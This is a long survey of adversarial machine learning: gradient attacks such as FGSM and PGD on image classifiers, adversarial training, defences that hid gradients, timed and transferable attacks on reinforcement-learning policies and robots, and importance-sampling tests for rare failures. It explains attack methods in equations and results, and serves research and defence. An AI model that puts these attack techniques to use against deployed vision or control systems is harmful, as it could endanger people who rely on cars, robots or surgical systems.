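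Many later papers date the subject from this discovery. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception and put the start in 2004, with the work on spam. Biggio has a stake in who came first because he led the 2013 work on PDF files, but Dalvi and colleagues had clearly shown the vulnerability of linear classifiers nine years before Szegedy and colleagues published. The PDF work had also used gradients and surrogates before then.

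The image results were new in that the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, whereas a reader can see 20 extra words in a message. They also covered the best image classifiers of the day, on a task where nobody had been trying to fool the classifier, and showed that high accuracy on ordinary pictures did not mean a network was using the features that people use. An example made for one network also often fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on entirely separate data. Security researchers had shown such transfer only between classifiers of the same type.

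The two groups also measured different things. One measured the smallest change that alters a label, which shows how sensitive a classifier is. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should instead assume that the attacker will use the whole budget to do as much damage as possible, and should repeat the attack with increasing budgets to produce a curve of accuracy against budget. One classifier may be more accurate than another without an attack but less accurate once the budget exceeds a small amount, as with the two Hotmail filters.

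### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow because it solved a separate optimisation problem for every picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step derived from the behaviour of a linear score.

Suppose a classifier computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the attacker may change each input xᵢ by at most ε. Changing xᵢ by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible shift is

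ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each input shifts the score by only 0.001, but together they shift it by 10. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is 0.1 × √10,000, which is also 10. The attacker has therefore moved the score by a full standard deviation by changing each input by a hundredth of one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, giving a typical shift of 0.1, so tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case.

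A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss L, the measure of error that training reduces, is roughly

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input i. The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(g)

The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Researchers applied this attack to game-playing policies in 2017.

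Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by at most ε, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the changes were visible but people could still read the digits. A network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. On a large network for classifying photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, changed the label of an example picture.

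### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A single step can miss the worst change because the slopes differ from place to place. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its starting value, Π returns it to the edge of its permitted range. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step to 0.54 becomes a step to 0.53. Attackers usually run the procedure from several random starting points within the limits and keep the most harmful result. Biggio and Roli note that image researchers had rediscovered a method already in use against other classifiers.

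Szegedy and colleagues had tried training a network on adversarial examples, but making them took too long to be practical. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones throughout training, aimed at the current version of the network. They weighted the loss on ordinary and altered digits equally. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a network of the original size, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90% on altered digits.

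The 17.9% is only a lower bound on the network's vulnerability, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) therefore used the stronger, many-step attack and stated the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over |ηᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

The network's weights are θ, and y is the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the designer solves the outer minimization, much as in a robust Markov decision process. Training alternates between the two, using projected gradient descent to find a harmful η for each picture and then adjusting θ to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

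Although changing θ also changes which η is worst, Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst η is still a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem requires the true maximum, though, and projected gradient descent usually finds only a good local one. The method also needs more computation. With ten attack steps per picture, each training update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

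*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) restates the argument for relying on this one attack, which is that a network that withstands projected gradient descent will also withstand a wide range of other attacks. This is plausible for attacks that stay within the same ε, if the search comes close to the maximum. The min-max problem does not limit the damage from changes that exceed ε, such as a small rotation of the picture.

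### Why adversarial examples exist and transfer

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets where ordinary data almost never falls, but which are spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by shifting an image of a digit steadily along the direction of the attack. The network misclassified the image over long continuous stretches, which is hard to reconcile with tiny pockets.

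Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train, so many small changes can add up, as in the formula above. Simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, as the theory predicts. The researchers also tested radial basis function networks, which are strongly nonlinear and give high confidence only near patterns they have learned. The network they tested still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. These networks generalise poorly, so they were not a practical solution.

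Linearity could also explain transfer. If different networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, the same changes will mislead them all into the same wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had chosen uniformly among the nine wrong answers. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks gave little protection. An attack aimed at only one of them still caused an 87.9% error rate in the average, compared with 91.1% for an attack aimed at all twelve.

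*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this theory. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one piece to another. If the theory were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line between them crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. This rules out a network that acts as one linear function over the whole distance, but a weaker version of the theory could still hold, since the slopes could change often along the way and still mostly push the score in the same direction. The success of the fast gradient sign method does not settle the matter either, because following the gradient for a short distance also works on many nonlinear functions.

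The number of inputs matters. Even if the weights shrink as inputs are added, so that the normal variation of the score stays the same, the attacker's shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. But adversarial training made the digit network much harder to fool without changing the number of pixels, so the features a network learns also matter.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards anything predictive, so networks use these patterns even though people don't notice them. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a review of the competing accounts, calls such features predictive but non-robust.

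The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) used pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture was altered slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new network trained from scratch on these pictures, most of whose labels looked wrong to a person, scored about 63% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, where guessing would give 10%. Because only the alterations connected the training pictures with their labels, they must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures. This offers a simple explanation of transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same faint patterns. However, in a published reply Preetum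 Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training required a lot of computation, so many researchers looked for defences that needed less, and most tested them with gradient attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one major conference that year, all meant to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

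*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can obscure the gradient. Rounding every pixel to one of a few levels "shatters" the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero. An attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Other defences randomly resize or crop the picture, so the gradient is different each time, and the attacker averages it over many random draws. A third group passes the picture through a long chain of repeated computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit, and the attacker replaces the chain with a simpler equivalent.

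An attacker can also work without the network's gradient. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues exposed weak evaluations with a method that compares the network's loss on two versions of a picture, one with a small random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. Repeating this with many patterns gives an estimate of the loss's slope, even if the network's own gradient is zero or misleading.

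Evaluators learned some warning signs from these failures. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the white-box attacks must be poor ones, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of an obscured gradient. It is also suspicious if one large step does more damage than many small ones, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit, since the attacker could then replace it with one from another class.

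Researchers then began to treat a list of five signs of obscured gradients as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that defences that add random noise to the network can pass this test even when most of their apparent robustness comes from obscured gradients. The list can therefore help identify bad evaluations, but an evaluation that shows none of the signs may still be unreliable.

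By 2020 most researchers accepted the advice of Carlini and colleagues that defences should be tested with attacks adapted to them, but following it proved difficult. That year Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had mostly tried to use adaptive attacks, and defeated all thirteen. They found no single method that worked on every defence, so for each one they had to identify which part was stopping the attack and choose a loss function that avoided it. The resulting attacks were often simpler than the designers' own.

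### RobustBench and the scores since 2020

Results were also hard to compare because each defence's designers ran their own evaluations. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, applies the same four attacks to every network. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses only the network's outputs. A picture counts as a success for the network only if all four attacks fail.

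A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to each new defence, so RobustBench restricts which networks it ranks. It generally excludes networks that have random outputs, have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, or run an optimisation procedure for each picture. It also lowers a network's score if someone submits a stronger attack. Even so, a designer who keeps adjusting a network to do well against the same four attacks can make it look safer than it is.

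The standard test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse raised the best score on this test from about 74% to 75%. The same network was more than 93% accurate on unaltered pictures. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues found in the same year that people's accuracy on attacked pictures levels off near 90%, because some of the permitted changes alter what the picture shows. Even so, after years of work on defences against a known type of attack, the network still failed on many pictures that people could label correctly.

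## The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning, from 2017

By 2017, deep reinforcement learning had produced policies that played Atari video games from the screen image alone, some of them better than people. These policies contained neural networks much like the image classifiers that small changes to an image could fool. In January, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) described an attacker who alters the screen image while an agent is still learning, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose. A month later, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that had finished training.

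### The preferred action as the label

The fast gradient sign method works by increasing a classifier's error, so the attacker needs to know the correct label. A game screen has no correct label. Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and used its own preferred action, a*, as the label. The loss is then

L(x) = −log π(a* | x)

and increasing it makes the policy less likely to choose a*.

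Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained with three algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) train a network that gives a probability for each action, so the formula applies directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) gives Q(x, a), an estimate of the return that will follow each action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the screen usually leaves that choice the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is in classifiers that round their pixels. To compute the attack, Huang and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q(x, a), but the DQN still played by taking the action with the highest estimate.

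The games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four frames, each scaled to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies, attacked up to three of the best and averaged the return over ten episodes.

They also compared three limits on the attacker. The L∞ limit allows every pixel to change by at most ε. The L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L1 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels. The researchers matched the three budgets, so ε = 0.001 across the 28,224 pixel values in four frames corresponds to an L1 budget of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

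In many cases the L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by at least half. That change is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered frame as one would erase the attack. For the same ε, the L1 attack did the most damage, but in one Pong frame it added a false ball below the real one, which might well mislead a person too. The L∞ results are therefore better evidence that policies had the same weakness as classifiers.

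Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially to the L∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This difference is uncertain because some combinations of game and algorithm had only one policy that performed well enough to test. A study published a month later also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most games, but not in Pong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether attacks computed on one policy would work on another trained for the same game. This was not obvious, because classifiers for the same task often share training images, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own experience, which depends on its random starting weights and its algorithm. The attacks worked best with full access to the victim, less well on a victim trained by the same algorithm, and least well on one trained by a different algorithm. Even these least effective attacks significantly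 reduced the return in most games. The L1 attacks were almost as effective after transfer. The attacker still needed access to the game to train a substitute policy.

### Attacks at chosen moments

Huang and colleagues attacked every frame separately. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) asked whether an attacker needed to do this much. They attacked an A3C policy for Pong. Adding random noise between 0 and 0.02 to each pixel did little harm, and noise had to reach about 0.05 to damage play severely, whereas the gradient attack was effective at ε = 0.001.

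Perturbing only every tenth frame at that ε was not very effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing one for each frame.

Kos and Song then used the victim's value function, its estimate of future return. They attacked only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a point. This method altered about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did much more damage.

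A state can be valuable whatever the agent does next, however, and an attack there is wasted. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a rule closer to what the attacker needs to know. Their strategically timed attack computes the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

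and strikes only if c(s) reaches a threshold. Suppose the Pong ball is about to pass the paddle, and the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.95 and "down" 0.01. The gap is 0.94, and the attacker strikes. When the ball is far away and all the actions have similar probabilities, the gap is near zero and the attacker waits. For a DQN, the rule uses probabilities computed from the Q-values.

At each time step it targets, the attack searches for a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than about 0.007 and makes the agent choose the action its policy ranks lowest. In five Atari games, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the reward as much on average as attacking all of them.

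Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the victim to a chosen state, which they called the enchanting attack. They trained a video-prediction model to predict the screen after any sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples again around those. It then perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

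Defenders can also use forecasts, to detect attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) predicted each frame from earlier frames and actions, then compared the policy's action probabilities on the predicted and observed frames. They treated a large difference as a sign of an attack, in which case the agent can act on the predicted frame instead. When half of all time steps were attacked, this method compared favourably with detectors that examine one image at a time. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

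### Wrong actions and lost reward

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. For a policy, the cost of taking action a in state s is the return it gives up:

Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a)

where Q* is the return that follows if the agent plays optimally afterwards and a* is now the best action. This cost can be zero. In Pong, Kos and Song found that the game's six actions produce only three different effects (up, down and no movement), so some changes of action change nothing. Others can be corrected before the ball arrives.

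Suppose a rally takes 100 decisions and only the last five determine whether the paddle reaches the ball. An attack that changes the first 95 has an error rate of 95% but doesn't affect the point, while one that changes only the last five makes the agent lose the point with an error rate of 5%. Ranking the attacks by classification error would wrongly place the harmless one first.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared two attacks on an agent playing the game JamesBond. Computing a new perturbation for every frame caused only 10% of the maximum possible loss of score, while adding one fixed perturbation to all frames caused 61%. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which prevented it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the separate perturbations pushed it towards different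 actions in different states.

The preference gap is also only a proxy for lost return, because it measures how strongly the policy prefers an action now, not what follows. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a model that predicts the next few states. The attacker tries every short sequence of wrong actions in the model and attacks only if one leads to a sufficiently bad state. One attacked step was enough in a driving simulator, where "bad" meant far from the centre of the road, while Pong and Breakout needed two. The researchers wrote the measure of danger by hand for each task, so these results do not show how easily an attacker could find the critical step in an unfamiliar task.

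*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence about what an attack should target. It compared five white-box attacks on each of four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and keep a running memory of its state. Across 20 simulated control tasks, the attack that changed the action probabilities most directly was the strongest in 12 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, while one that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future return was the strongest in 32.

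### Perturbations shared between games

If policies fail because their image networks behave like classifiers, explanations of adversarial examples in classifiers should apply to policies too. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these examples arise because networks are nearly linear, and Ilyas and colleagues that they arise because networks rely on faint but predictive patterns. If either explanation is right, one perturbation should work on many inputs and many networks.

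Korkmaz (2021) tested this with DQN-type policies by computing a perturbation from a single random frame and adding it to every frame of another episode, either in the same game or in a different one. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of equal size did little harm. The table gives the loss of score as a percentage of the gap between the scores from normal play and from always choosing the worst action. Both methods search for a small change that switches the action, but the sparse method favours changing fewer pixels.

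| Game attacked | Random noise | Same game, sparse method | Different game, sparse method | Different game, other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BankHeist | 8 | 76 | 50 | 2 |
| RoadRunner | 3 | 96 | 82 | 92 |
| JamesBond | 4 | 61 | 91 | 30 |
| CrazyClimber | 5 | 98 | 99 | 4 |
| TimePilot | 3 | 52 | 31 | 2 |
| Pong | 5 | 100 | 95 | 97 |

A perturbation from one game damaged play in all the others tested when it was found with the sparse method, but perturbations found with the other method did no more damage than random noise in three of the six games. Perturbations can therefore transfer between games, but how well they do so depends on how the attacker searches for them.

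Korkmaz concludes that the games contain faint patterns that policies learn to use. Some of the perturbations consistently pushed the victim towards one action, as a pattern associated with that action would. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions moved to the same action. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the policies' sensitivity to the same perturbations across games as a sign that policies are approximately linear. Both interpretations support the view that policies and classifiers are vulnerable for similar reasons. However, the policies also had similar networks and received similarly processed images, which could make them sensitive to the same perturbations whatever the games contained. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that the altered patterns were predictive by training a new classifier on them alone, but Korkmaz did no equivalent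 test.

Adversarial training did not remove the shared weakness. Korkmaz applied perturbations computed for ordinary policies to policies trained to resist attacks. When the perturbation came from the same game, it caused 40% of the maximum loss in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong, compared with 2% to 6% for random noise. One computed in CrazyClimber caused a 55% loss in RoadRunner and 66% in Pong.

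### Natural changes and adversarially trained policies

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) replaced the optimised perturbations with ordinary changes to the image, such as blurring, compression, brightness changes, rotation and shifts of a pixel or two. These changes use no information about the policy. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees caused 99.7% of the possible loss of score, compared with 98.2% for an optimised attack. In JamesBond, shifting the image by one pixel caused a loss of 87%, compared with 45% for the optimised attack.

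The two kinds of change are not limited in the same way, since moving a picture by one pixel can alter many pixel values by large amounts. Korkmaz compared them using a measure of how different two images look to people, and many of the natural changes were smaller by that measure. The strength of each change also varied from game to game, so the changes were not a random sample of what a camera might record.

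The study's stronger claim is that ordinary policies withstand natural changes better than adversarially trained ones. The evidence is mixed at the fixed settings used for the comparison, where most changes severely damaged the performance of both kinds of policy. Blurring caused a 98% performance loss in an ordinary BankHeist policy but only 0.3% in one adversarially trained policy, although a second method of adversarial training gave no such protection. The claim rests mainly on further tests that varied the strength of each change. In these tests, an adversarially trained policy failed over a wide range of brightness shifts that barely affected the ordinary one.

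Korkmaz argues that optimised attacks mostly add fine detail, so a policy trained against them learns to resist changes in fine detail and becomes more sensitive to broad ones such as brightness. The brightness and blurring results fit this explanation. The compression result fits less well, because compression also removes fine detail but caused a 96% loss in the same policy that withstood blurring. The study still shows that resistance to changes within ε can come with greater vulnerability to changes outside it. Adversarially trained classifiers have the same limitation.

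### The objection that attackers cannot edit pixels

All these optimised attacks require the attacker to alter the network's input. Gleave and colleagues object that an attacker usually can't do this. A trader, for instance, can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data, but can't change how other people's orders appear there. Korkmaz adds that researchers often assume the attacker knows how the policy was trained and can run demanding calculations in real time. Lin, Liu and colleagues had kept to video games partly because attacking a physical robot at every time step was still difficult.

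*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) addresses the problem of calculating perturbations in time. It uses perturbations that do not depend on the current observation, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. The paper assumes the attacker can read the victim's memory but cannot rewrite it or reset the game. Kos and Song's reused perturbations and Korkmaz's fixed ones also suggest that an attacker need not calculate a new perturbation for every observation. The attacker must still find a way to alter the victim's input, which is the main difficulty.

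Natural changes, such as a knocked camera or a change in lighting, avoid that difficulty because they need no attacker. But they are less useful to someone who wants to cause a particular failure at a particular time.

Another reply is to put the perturbation on a real object. Two 2017 papers, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Lin, Hong and colleagues, suggested that paint on a road or sign might confuse a self-driving car. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) designed patterned cubes and cylinders in simulation, printed them and placed them near a real robot arm. The objects misled the arm's policy, though slightly less successfully than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and printing. This attacker only needs to leave an object where the camera can see it. But the pattern has to work from different viewpoints and distances, so the result does not show that changes as faint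 as those in the Atari experiments would work in the physical world.

### Average error and feedback

One possible cause of the weakness is the error measure that training minimises. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that when perturbations are too small to change which action is really best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. An agent therefore need not give up normal performance to resist such attacks. But trained agents only approximate that policy, and conventional algorithms keep the approximation error small on average, not everywhere.

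Suppose states are points on a line from 0 to 1, and a policy makes mistakes only in 100 intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. The policy is wrong in 0.1% of states, so it does very well in ordinary use. But every state is within about 0.005 of a mistake, so an attacker who can shift the observation by that much can always cause one. Li and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, a small average error allows such attacks across almost the whole state space, while a small maximum error confines them to a narrow region.

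The theorem shows only what average error permits, and the evidence is divided on whether real networks' mistakes are scattered in this way. Kos and Song mapped the actions an agent chose for slightly altered versions of one frame and found a fragmented pattern, but Korkmaz's shared perturbations suggest a more regular one. As a practical test, Li and colleagues trained agents to reduce an approximation of the maximum error. In four Atari games, these agents scored about the same with and without a ten-step gradient attack.

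This cause would apply equally to classifiers and does not depend on trial-and-error learning. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) tested three kinds of surgical-robot policy that learn from recorded demonstrations. Random noise had little effect, while optimised changes cut the policies' success rates by 63% to 67% on average. Suturing was more vulnerable than removing debris because a small error in direction can misplace or break the needle.

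A policy's actions affect its later inputs, and this feedback, which a classifier lacks, can make the policy vulnerable to small changes. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started simulated robots from two almost identical states and measured how quickly their paths separated. If the gap is proportional to e^(λt) after t steps, it grows exponentially when λ is positive. With λ = 0.1, for example, it becomes about 148 times larger in 50 steps. In the four more complex tasks, all involving walking or running robots, λ was positive for policies from three leading algorithms and zero without any control. Tilting a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to a clearly different path after 50 steps and a different total reward.

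The policies in this experiment received the true state throughout. As with Doyle's controller, the instability arose from the interaction between the controller and the machine. Here, however, the differences stayed within bounds, and the policies still performed well on average. In simpler tasks such as balancing a pole, rewards recovered after a small disturbance, so feedback can correct errors as well as amplify them.

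The timing experiments of Zhang and colleagues show both effects. The table gives the scores of one of their agents, R2-Dreamer, on four control tasks. Each score is a fraction of the maximum, averaged over perturbation sizes up to 0.12. The optimised attack lowers the agent's estimate of its future return.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Optimised attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.91 | 0.44 |
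| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Three clean frames between attacks let the agent recover most of its performance. Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the same number of frames in the second, which suggests that some of the harm outlasted the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to false information left in the agent's memory, but a robot that had already fallen over would produce the same pattern with its memory intact. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) raises a related doubt about earlier studies of lasting damage in robot policies. Those studies did not compare attacks with ordinary disturbances of the same size and duration, so they could not show whether the harm lasted because the perturbation was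 adversarial or only because it was long and large.

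## Searching for rare failures as a test, since 2018

A policy can also fail in rare situations that nobody has tampered with, and random tests usually miss these. When each episode has a probability p of failure, the chance that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs enough episodes that a policy with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

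(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in all. Such low rates still matter for a policy in wide use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After just under 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test with as many episodes as the training would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. When the researchers used random tests to choose the most reliable of 50 versions saved during training, 36 never failed, so the tests could not rank them. Taking the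 last version would not have worked either, because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested the agent more often from starting conditions where it was likely to fail. To find these, they used a predictor f(x), which estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a starting condition x. Learning to predict failures requires many examples, but the finished agent rarely fails. Earlier versions of the same agent fail far more often, and developers can record those failures during training without running extra tests. The researchers trained a small neural network on these records to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out records from the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often.

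The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar situations to the finished one. The predictor may still overestimate the finished agent's risk, but this does little harm if it overestimates by the same factor everywhere, because the ranking of starting conditions by risk stays the same.

To find a single failure, the tester draws thousands of possible starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. Estimating the failure rate takes more care. If P(x) is the probability of start x in ordinary use, the tester samples starts with probability

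Q(x) proportional to P(x)·√f(x)

Because of the square root, a start four times as likely to cause failure gets only twice the extra sampling. This leaves enough tests for moderately risky starts, which also contribute to the total. The tester draws a start from P and keeps it with probability √f(x). This step adds little computation because running the predictor takes much less than running an episode.

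The raw failure count is now far too high, so the tester multiplies each failure by an importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and computes

estimated failure rate = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)/n

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This method, known as importance sampling, gives the right answer on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as Q gives some probability to every start that can cause a failure.

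Suppose hazardous starts occur once in 10,000 episodes and make the agent fail 10% of the time, and no other start causes failures. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester who draws hazardous starts half the time gives each one a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 have hazardous starts and about 50 of those fail, so the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

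or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than five million episodes to be as precise, and 1,000 ordinary episodes would have only a 1% chance of containing even one failure.

### Savings in driving and humanoid control

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. Each start was a standing pose for the humanoid and a randomly generated track for the car, which failed if it hit a wall. The first two rows of the table give the median for five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three.

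| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. The savings were much smaller for estimating the failure rate, about 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. An estimate has to sample all the kinds of failure that contribute to the rate, while a search can stop at the first failure and may find the same weakness every time.

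### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the agent in the worked example also fails from a second kind of hazardous start, just as rare and just as dangerous, which the predictor mistakes for ordinary. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000. Each test includes 500 episodes with apparently ordinary starts, and a failure of the second kind appears among them in about one test in 200. In the other 199, the tester reports about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with the same reassuring standard error of 14%. In the test where the failure appears, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 2 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Over many tests, the estimates average to the true rate.

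A tester who drew only starts that the predictor flagged would never see failures from the other starts, and reweighting could not correct for this. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), which tests how a model's predictions respond to people's actions, samples all actions equally by default, partly for this reason. A compromise is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when looking for rare errors in language models. If that share is λ, no weight can exceed 1/λ, which limits how far one unexpected failure can distort the estimate but doesn't make the missed failures easier to find.

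Errors like these occur in practice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often language models trained to write secure code still write insecure code. They made failures common by reversing the effect of that training, sampled 1,024 programs and weighted the failures. They then compared the estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. In one task, the altered model produced none of the failing programs in the direct count. The weighted estimate was about 1% of that count, and its 95% interval extended only to 2%. In another task with no overlap, the estimate was 11 times too high. In the six cases where the altered model reproduced at least 94% of the failures, the estimates were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the direct count.

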